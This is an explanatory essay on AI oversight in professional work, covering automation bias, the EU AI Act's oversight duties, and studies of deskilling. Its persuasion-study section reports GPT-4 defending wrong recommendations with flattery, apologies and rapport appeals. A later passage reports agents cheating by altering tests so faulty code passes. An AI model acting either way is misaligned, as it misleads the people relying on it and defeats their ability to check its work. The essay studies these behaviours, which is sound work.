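They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

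Participants with AI could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Shaw and Nave had given it hidden instructions so that, on each puzzle, it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they submitted that answer about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident.

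Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the AI to support their own reasoning. However, they counted every wrong answer that someone took from the chatbot as surrender, even if the person had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

The 80% figure also overstates the harm the chatbot did, because people often make these mistakes without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better measure. It is an average over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points.

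Participants had some reason to follow the chatbot. It was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. Participants probably also knew that ChatGPT usually gets such puzzles right, since the researchers had to secretly instruct it to get them wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But participants mostly failed to tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, even though every puzzle contained all the information they needed to check them.

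### What money and feedback changed

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit (72% against 75%).

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested a way to make participants more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. It also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so its members were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

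The chatbot's mistakes still lowered people's accuracy, even when they had good reasons to be careful. People with the money and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, nearly 19 points below the 64.2% they scored when they had to solve a puzzle without it.

Shaw and Nave gave participants the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback may be harder to provide at work than money. A consultant who recommends a brand may not learn for a year whether the advice was good, if ever. A firm could imitate the feedback by slipping a few memos with known errors into a reviewer's pile and later telling her which errors she missed. Shaw and Nave didn't test this, but a firm could try it at little cost.

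Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. The participants were solving short puzzles unrelated to their work. An accountant checking accounts knows more about what a mistake looks like, but many of the BCG consultants accepted GPT-4's choice of brand even though they were working in their own field.

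### Arguing with GPT-4

People who doubt a model's answer often ask the model about it. Some consultants in the BCG trial did this, and GPT-4 reassured them by confidently defending the wrong brand. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports a closer study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers during the brand case. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

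When consultants first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 added more statistics and information to support it. If they objected again, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises to be thorough and open, but the recommendation stayed the same. Replies to further challenges contained a wider mix of appeals to the model's credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. One included an apology for the confusion, followed by a suggestion that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

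Kate Kellogg of MIT, one of the researchers, calls this "persuasion bombing". Her colleague Hila Lifshitz concludes that the whole approach of keeping a human in the loop "is compromised".

Downes (2026) objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. A business student might also defend an answer against a professor's judgement, and a model asked to validate its answer will imitate how people respond to the same request.

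The age of the model is a serious problem, because developers have changed how models respond to criticism many times since 2023 and nobody seems to have repeated the study with a current one. The doubt about whether the task had a correct answer is less convincing. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the same brand, which suggests that a careful reader of the documents would usually choose it. Their shared BCG training might explain some of that agreement, but so many would probably not have agreed if there were no correct answer.

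The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that arguing with GPT-4 made anyone's recommendation worse. The number of prompts is oddly high, at about 60 for each of the 72 consultants in a case that took most people around half an hour. The total may therefore include prompts from consultants who never challenged the model.

Lifshitz's conclusion goes further than this evidence allows, but the practical advice that Walsh passes on, to check facts outside the chat, is sound. A model's defence of a wrong answer may read much like its defence of a right one, and a model that gives in at the first objection may be giving up a right answer. The reviewer therefore learns little from the reply and would learn more from opening the spreadsheet.

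The researchers also suggest using separate models as "judge agents" to criticise the first model's output. This takes less of a person's time, but a judge trained on similar text may miss the same problems.

The small hiring test by Ma and colleagues is closer to current conditions because participants used a 2026 agent. Most participants who got far enough to make the expected error submitted work containing it, which suggests that people did not become good at catching mistakes when the models improved.

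### Fewer errors and weaker reviews

As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them. In an invented example, a model drafts 100 pricing memos and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with a serious error | 20 | 5 |
| Share of those errors the reviewer catches | 70% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 1 |
| Errors that reach the client | 6 | 4 |
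| Reviewing time per error caught | 1 hour 11 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Clients are better off with the newer model, because they get four bad memos instead of six. But the reviews now help very little. Without them, clients would get five bad memos instead of four, and the firm would save nearly 17 hours of work.

Spending 17 hours on reviews to catch one bad memo is worthwhile if the mistake could lose a client worth $2 million a year, but not if it would only lead to an awkward phone call.

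The table also leaves out good memos that the reviewer makes worse. If she mistakes something correct for an error in two of the 95 good memos and changes it, clients get six bad memos, one more than if nobody had reviewed them.

### When the model is the better judge

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did something similar. Those using the 85% program would have been right about 85 times in 100 if they had accepted every recommendation, but with their changes they were right about 74 times. In every 100 applications, they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than mistaken ones. Recruiters using the 75% program fixed about as many mistakes as they introduced. Those who were told their program was correct more than 99% of the time were still right only about 85% of the time, because they kept overruling it.

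Collins therefore concludes that the recruiters, if anything, deferred to the model too little, and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of following the usual advice to keep them alert.

Other experiments support the general point. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and to outperform the person alone when the person was stronger. Kohnen takes this meta-analysis as a starting point in *What Makes Human-AI Collaboration Work in Organisations*.

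This standard is demanding, since a combination can do much better than an unaided person and still fail it. The recruiters with the always-correct program improved by more than 12 points, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Models have overtaken people at many more tasks since these experiments, so human corrections probably make results worse on more tasks than they did in 2024.

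Suppose a diagnostic system correctly diagnoses 80% of difficult cases, and the physician who reviews its diagnoses would get 40% of the same cases right on her own. These figures are invented.

If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 cases, only the system will be right in about 48 (0.8 × 0.6) and only the physician in about 8 (0.2 × 0.4). If she insists on her own answer whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from the system's 80% to her 40%. Even if she overruled the system only when she was right, accuracy would rise by 8 points, to 88%.

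In practice, some cases are hard for everyone, so the physician has even fewer chances to help. If a firm has measured a similar gap on a task its own staff do, the responsible choice is to let the model decide, and a manager who insists on human judgement needs a reason.

### What average accuracy leaves out

One such reason is that some mistakes cost far more than others. In the pricing example, suppose the older model's six remaining errors are obvious slips that cost $1,000 each, and the newer model's four are subtle misjudgements that cost $5,000 each. Total losses rise from $6,000 to $20,000 even though there are fewer errors. Reviewers at such a firm would be more useful spending an afternoon on the three or four memos that could do serious damage than spreading their time evenly over all 100.

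A model's mistakes also tend to repeat. Ten firms that ask the same model about a market may all get the same wrong answer, whereas ten analysts who misjudge it will probably do so in different ways, and a colleague might notice the disagreement. Different models can also make the same mistake. In the simulated delivery business described earlier, several models took part, but 46 of 47 completed attempts got the count of phone reports wrong. Comparing the answers would not have shown that the remaining one was right.

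A high test score is less reassuring if an agent got it by cheating, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half. These rates come from Gray Swan's own tests and may be quite different in ordinary office work. But a firm using one of the worst models needs someone to check how the agent did the work as well as the result.

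Many professionals also have information that the model lacks, though Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not, since the program could use much the same facts about each applicant. The pricing analyst who remembers that two large accounts left after a small price increase can improve on a model that wasn't given that fact. Telling the model about the accounts may work even better than overruling it, as it did when Tomitsuka and colleagues explained the purpose of the couriers' bonuses.

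The most difficult problem is finding out who the better judge is. Without the maths test that every applicant had taken, Dell'Acqua could not have shown that the recruiters made things worse. An ordinary employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how those it rejected would have done. A company choosing between three brands sees the result only for the one it picks, and only once. The case for delegation is strong where firms can measure accuracy on many similar decisions, as in diagnosis or forecasting. For a lot of professional judgement they can't, and it is often at least as hard to prove that the model judges better as to prove that the manager does.

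### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
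- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

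Most office work falls outside Article 14 because the Act defines high risk by what a system is for. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a job, a loan or a university place, as well as uses in policing, border control and the courts. AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, is also included. An agent that writes a pricing memo, a product specification, an advertisement or a sales forecast is not covered, however much money depends on it. The entry on courts covers AI that helps judges decide cases, so it does not apply to a lawyer who drafts a filing with ChatGPT, who is subject to the court's own rules instead.

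Personnel departments are the main exception, because a program that filters job applications, like the one Dell'Acqua's recruiters used, would normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to catch mistakes, but it sets no standard for how many they catch. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had experience, knew how accurate their program was, and could overrule it whenever they liked. An employer could cite all of this as evidence of compliance, yet the recruiters' oversight made the 85% program's results worse.

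Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the score.

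### Prompts that make people think first

Software can also ask people to think before the model produces anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research with 297 workers. Each person wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a large client.

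For the first brief, about half of the participants had a version of the tool that asked questions before writing a draft. It asked what the brief should say, who would read it and what it should achieve, then offered choices about how to analyse the problem, how to structure the brief and what to take into account. The others had an ordinary chat window beside a document. For the second brief, everyone had the ordinary chat window.

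People who had answered the questions wrote better briefs. Another model, marking from 1 to 4, scored their briefs only 0.09 points higher on average. Human markers, who read a fifth of the briefs, scored them 0.44 points higher. They may have been more generous because they saw the original formatting, and these briefs had more headings. The same participants still wrote better second briefs, when they no longer had the questions, and they also gave the model clearer instructions.

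Three days later, the researchers asked participants what the briefs they had submitted under their own names were about. Only 46% of those who had used the ordinary tool throughout could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 65% of those who had answered the questions. Barely half of the participants replied to this survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In the same experiment, 40% of participants pasted a large part of the assignment word for word into the chat while working on the second brief, even though the best five briefs would each earn a £20 bonus. Kewenig and colleagues see this as a sign that many were handing over the task, though some may have gone on to give the model plenty of guidance.

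No one planted errors in the drafts, so the study can't show that such questions help people catch a model's mistakes. They might help, because a writer who has already decided what a brief needs to achieve can check the draft against that instead of judging only whether it reads well. The researchers also did not publish their plan of analysis in advance, and Microsoft sells tools of this kind.

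The questions raised the average time for the first brief from about 16 minutes to 28. Participants also found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful. Kewenig and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the method that most reduced overreliance on AI-made plans was not the one people found most helpful. A software company that chooses features by user ratings would probably remove the questions, so an employer who wants them may have to ask for them.

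## What happens to skill when the model is taken away

Reviewers can catch a model's mistakes only if they have the skill to recognise them, and relying on the model may weaken that skill. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test people without the model, because a person may still do good work with it while their own skill declines.

To show that AI has weakened a skill, researchers need to measure how well people work without the model, both before and after a period of using it. They also need a similar group that never had the model, because scores change for other reasons. In an invented example, a firm's pricing analysts score 70 out of 100 on a set of cases in January, work with a model all year, and score 62 without it in December. Analysts in another office, who have no model, go from 70 to 64 because the market has become harder to predict. The model then accounts for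 about two of the eight lost points.

Never-skilling is easier to test than the loss of an existing skill. Graduates who have never priced anything have no earlier skill to measure, so researchers can train some with the model and others without it, then test them all without it. This can take an afternoon, whereas a skill built up over fifteen years probably takes much longer to fade. Most experiments so far have been short ones like this.

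Even a good test can fail to distinguish lost ability from lack of effort. Someone who gives up on a problem without the model may have forgotten how to solve it, or may not feel like trying. The employer gets the same unfinished work either way, but a lost skill takes longer to recover than the willingness to try, which can return the same day.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is one of the clearest tests of never-skilling in a professional task. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once, to do two short tasks with it. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half could also ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. All the programmers then took a quiz without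 AI on how Trio works, what pieces of Trio code do and what is wrong with faulty code.

Programmers who had the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap that large would occur about one time in a hundred. The chatbot didn't clearly save time, although everyone who had it finished the second task and four of the 26 without it did not.

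More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

The gap was widest on finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without the chatbot running into more errors, typically three compared with one, and having to work out what each meant. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas the quiz tested.

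Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the chatbot users into six groups.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
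| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with the programmers who had no AI. So the chatbot did no visible harm to people who used it to understand Trio. People who pasted the chatbot's code scored about the same as those who typed it out, which suggests that copying by hand teaches very little.

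These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the chatbot. A programmer who asks only about concepts can probably write the code anyway, and one who keeps pasting in error messages may have been struggling from the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm skill more than a chatbot does, because they leave the programmer with less to do.

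BCG's consultants, by contrast, did no worse without AI after using ChatGPT for data science, but Shen and Tamkin's quiz was a more careful test, refined over several pilot studies. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI but did no better afterwards on their own. This suggests they learned little from the help, not that they lost a skill.

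### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for a US college entrance exam. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question.

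| Last three questions | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI before | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 73% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could solve those problems by asking it. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers fell from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

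A 6-point effect still matters, but it is unlikely to be deskilling, since people don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group was in practice, having just worked through eleven problems unaided, while many of those who had used the assistant had not really solved any since the short test. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That would explain the skipping, although annoyance at losing the assistant might too. Participants were paid the same whether or not they answered, whereas an analyst who skips the hard part of a forecast has to explain why.

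The assistant seemed to harm the performance of people who used it for answers. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the last three problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group.

But people who had the assistant and never used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%, though neither group had used AI. They were probably better at fractions to begin with, and the test of only three easy problems was too crude to detect the difference. Some of the people who asked for answers may likewise have started out worse.

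### The endoscopists

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of how well doctors search.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an image-recognition program, not a language model, to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The program was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before and in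 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

The study measures unaided work before and after a period of use, but it has no comparison group of clinics that never got the program. Anything else that changed that winter could explain some or all of the decline.

- Different patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come.
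- A heavier workload. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have spent less time on each one, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.
- Regression to the mean. The fall was largest in the two clinics with the highest rates at the start, which may simply have had a lucky autumn.
- The time of year, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists among the possible explanations.

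Another of the study's figures suggests that the patients had changed. Even with the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Patients with fewer adenomas would easily explain this, while a loss of skill would have to outweigh the program's help. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

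If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been trying less hard rather than losing the ability, though a missed adenoma matters just as much to the patient either way. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

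A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a detection program. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no clear change between the first and last periods in either group.

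This study is better evidence than the Polish one in some ways, because the researchers planned it in advance and collected more examinations per doctor. But it has no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. The figures for the experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall of up to about five points. The program hadn't helped those doctors in the first place, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case removing it would have had little effect on them.

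Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped completely. If both results are right, the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether. They also cite a Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though long studies have the same problem with ordinary practice.

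Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with a detection program did better on quality measures in their later examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

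### Why some people keep what they gained

The main example of workers keeping their gains comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, they resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and agents who had worked with it kept their gains when it was down. They were employees doing their normal job, so the finding deserves more weight than one from a ten-minute exercise with fractions.

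*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with or without AI, then took an exam without it. Students who had practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice than those without AI but worse in the exam, and they didn't recognise that their performance had suffered. A version that gave hints instead of solutions prevented this loss, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

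Knowing that too much AI help can harm learning may not stop people from overusing it. In another study, students trained at a game and could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that the students understood that overusing the help would hurt their learning but asked for it anyway when they reached a difficult position. A gap in performance remained in tests weeks after the training, so this is some of the better evidence that the harm lasts.

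The results most likely differ because of what the person still has to do. A support agent reads a suggested reply, decides whether it suits the customer, sends it and sees how the customer reacts. She does this many times a day, so she keeps practising while seeing new examples. A student who asks for the solution to an equation skips the steps that the exam will test. The quiz scores of the Trio programmers fit this explanation, as does a study by Lehmann and colleagues, also summarised by Maier and colleagues. It found that access to a language model made no difference to learning on average, but that asking it for solutions was associated with less understanding and asking for explanations with more.

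Still, this compares very different studies. A support agent can learn a good answer to a common complaint by reading it a few times, but students don't learn algebra that way. The agents also had to do the same job the next day, while the students may have cared mostly about finishing the exercise.

If the explanation is right, near-total delegation should be bad for learning, which fits what BCG's self-automators reported. The evidence from the support agents and students can't show whether it is also bad for people who already have the skill.

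Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides a little evidence about workers who suddenly lose the model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code once ChatGPT was banned, while experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks. The programmers don't seem to have forgotten how to code, but ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. The improvement may reflect the quality of ChatGPT's code at the time more than anyone's skill.

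### Feedback that reduced requests for answers

Maier and colleagues cite research in which guardrails discouraged weaker learners, and other research in which students got round them. A professional with a deadline would probably open a different chatbot. In August 2026, Maier and colleagues therefore tested whether people would use a model differently if it still gave complete answers but also described how they were using it.

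In one experiment, 704 people in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Some had no AI during practice either. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the complete answer only if asked. After each practice problem, about half of those with the assistant got a short message from a language model. The message described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It didn't tell them to ask for less help.

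Among people with the assistant, the feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. The difference looks smaller in plain percentages: people who got the feedback solved about 66% of the test, compared with about 60% for those with the assistant but no feedback and 65% for those who never had AI. So the feedback brought people back to about where they would have been without AI.

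The feedback seems mainly to have interrupted the habit of asking for complete answers. About as many people asked for at least one with the feedback as with the assistant alone. But across all the groups with the assistant, people who had just asked for a complete answer also requested the next one about 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding effort with points that had no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had done the work, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. People under this scheme used the assistant less overall, but they did no better on the test and may have done slightly worse. The scheme discouraged people from asking for help without showing them which kinds of help were useful.

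The evidence that the feedback helped is borderline. Maier and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and their results pass it. But the usual two-sided margin of error for the test scores is just wide enough to include no effect. They tested people immediately, so the results don't show whether any benefit lasted until the next day.

Access to the assistant alone did little harm in this experiment. Users who received no feedback or points scored 62%, compared with 65% for people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of these users ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had mainly used the assistant for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have made people pause, though the two experiments differed in other ways. Office agents usually produce the finished memo unless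 someone stops them.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Not every lost skill matters. Many people who could once do long division in their heads now use a calculator, and few of them miss it. Keeping up a skill also takes time. If an accountant needs a skill once in five years and could relearn it in two days, practising it for an hour a week would take around 240 hours and save about 16.

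The usual reply is that a skill needed to review a tool's output is different from one needed only when the tool breaks. An accountant whose calculator breaks can see that it has broken and has time to switch to working by hand. A language model can return a bad forecast that looks like a good one. The reviewer then doesn't know that she needs her old skill, so she can't relearn it in time.

Shen and Tamkin made much the same distinction when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, because a programmer can fix a mistake in spelling or punctuation with a quick search or a question to an AI. They kept questions on reading code and finding faults, the skills people need to check what a model has written. The chatbot's users fell furthest behind on finding faults, so they seem to have missed out on the skill that matters most for oversight.

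Some skills also matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which students need to learn before algebra even though a calculator can handle them. Similarly, a pricing analyst who never works through a demand estimate may not develop a sense of which estimates are believable, though she can safely forget how to write a spreadsheet formula.

But the reply assumes that reviewers improve the results. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made the better programs' recommendations worse by overruling them. For tasks like this, the case for preserving everyone's skill is weak. A firm still needs a few people who can measure the model's accuracy and take over if it fails, and they need regular cases to practise on. It will also need to train their successors, which is harder if it hires fewer juniors.

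Deskilling is probably harmless where failures are obvious, where relearning is quick, or where a firm has good evidence that the model does better without a reviewer, but much professional judgement meets none of these conditions.

### The missing long study

No long study has yet followed professionals who delegate most of their judgement to a language model. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that existing studies mostly measure immediate performance and short-term retention. They treat lasting decline as a hypothesis, and built a mathematical model of how human and machine abilities might affect each other. The model can show what would follow from certain assumptions, but not whether anyone has got worse at their job. In one of the longer studies they describe, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions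 over four months.

The evidence for never-skilling is therefore stronger than the evidence for deskilling. In randomised experiments, programmers and school students learned less when a model could do the work for them. The best-known evidence that experts lose an existing skill is the Polish study, but its result has several other possible explanations. The study also concerned a program that marks spots on a screen, and the doctors still did the whole examination themselves. A consultant who hands over an entire case gets much less practice than they did, so she can take little reassurance from the lack of a clear loss among Norwegian doctors.

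Workers' own impressions can't replace the missing evidence, because people can fail to notice the harm. The students who did worse in their mathematics exam didn't notice it. People sometimes do, though. The Trio programmers who had the chatbot reported learning less than those without it, and some admitted to feeling lazy.

A useful study would be expensive but not complicated. A consulting firm could give all its analysts a set of cases to solve without AI, then randomly choose which teams may delegate whole analyses to a model for the next two years. Every six months, everyone would solve new cases unaided, with a bonus for good answers to give them a reason to try. Some cases should include a model's work with planted errors, because catching those is the skill the firm most needs to keep. A second unaided test a few weeks after the first would help show whether analysts had lost the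 ability or were only out of practice.

The hardest part of studying how AI affects skill might be finding people who don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about a quarter still did.

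## Jobs, hiring and the training of successors

An employer has little reason to worry about a worker's fading skill if it no longer needs the worker. People who worry about AI and professional jobs often make three claims together:

- Workers who only pass on a model's output show that they can be replaced.
- Firms have stopped hiring juniors because models do junior work.
- With fewer juniors now, there will later be too few experienced people to judge a model's work.

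Any of these could be true without the others.

### Do workers who delegate invite replacement?

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers who studied BCG's self-automators, argues that people who only pass on a model's output show that they can be replaced. An analyst who pastes her manager's email into a model and forwards the reply is doing work the manager could do in two minutes. An author who learned that Claude had written 90% of a ghostwritten post might question why they had paid the agency.

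A firm might still pay an analyst who forwards a model's memos, because someone has to brief the model, remember the deadline and answer for mistakes. But one person can do that for many memos, so a firm with eight such analysts may not need them all. The argument that models will replace analysts is therefore more convincing about the size of the team than about whether the job will exist.

It also assumes that the employer can tell who is delegating, which is difficult when people disguise AI-written work. Incentives now often favour delegating. Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively, and someone who delegates their work and finishes early may look more productive than a careful colleague.

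Employers' accounts of job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in May 2024 that AI had helped it cut spending on outside marketing agencies by 25%. A year later, its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again, because cost-cutting had lowered quality there. This doesn't show that the marketing cuts were a mistake, since customer service is different work. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to present itself as an efficient user of AI.

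A chief executive would rather tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than admit to hiring too many people in 2021. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) places the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT. Firms seldom publish what we would need to know to test whether AI explains their redundancies: what the people who left used to do, how much of it a model now does, and whether the work got worse.

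### How researchers measure exposure

Most employment studies compare occupations by their "exposure" to AI, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a model could do or help with. A common measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, scores the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do this, and 0 otherwise.

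A hypothetical market analyst has ten equally important tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, and with extra software it could do the same for another four. It could not help with the last two, such as visiting customers. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the analyst's exposure is (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6. Researchers then rank all occupations by this score and divide them into five groups.

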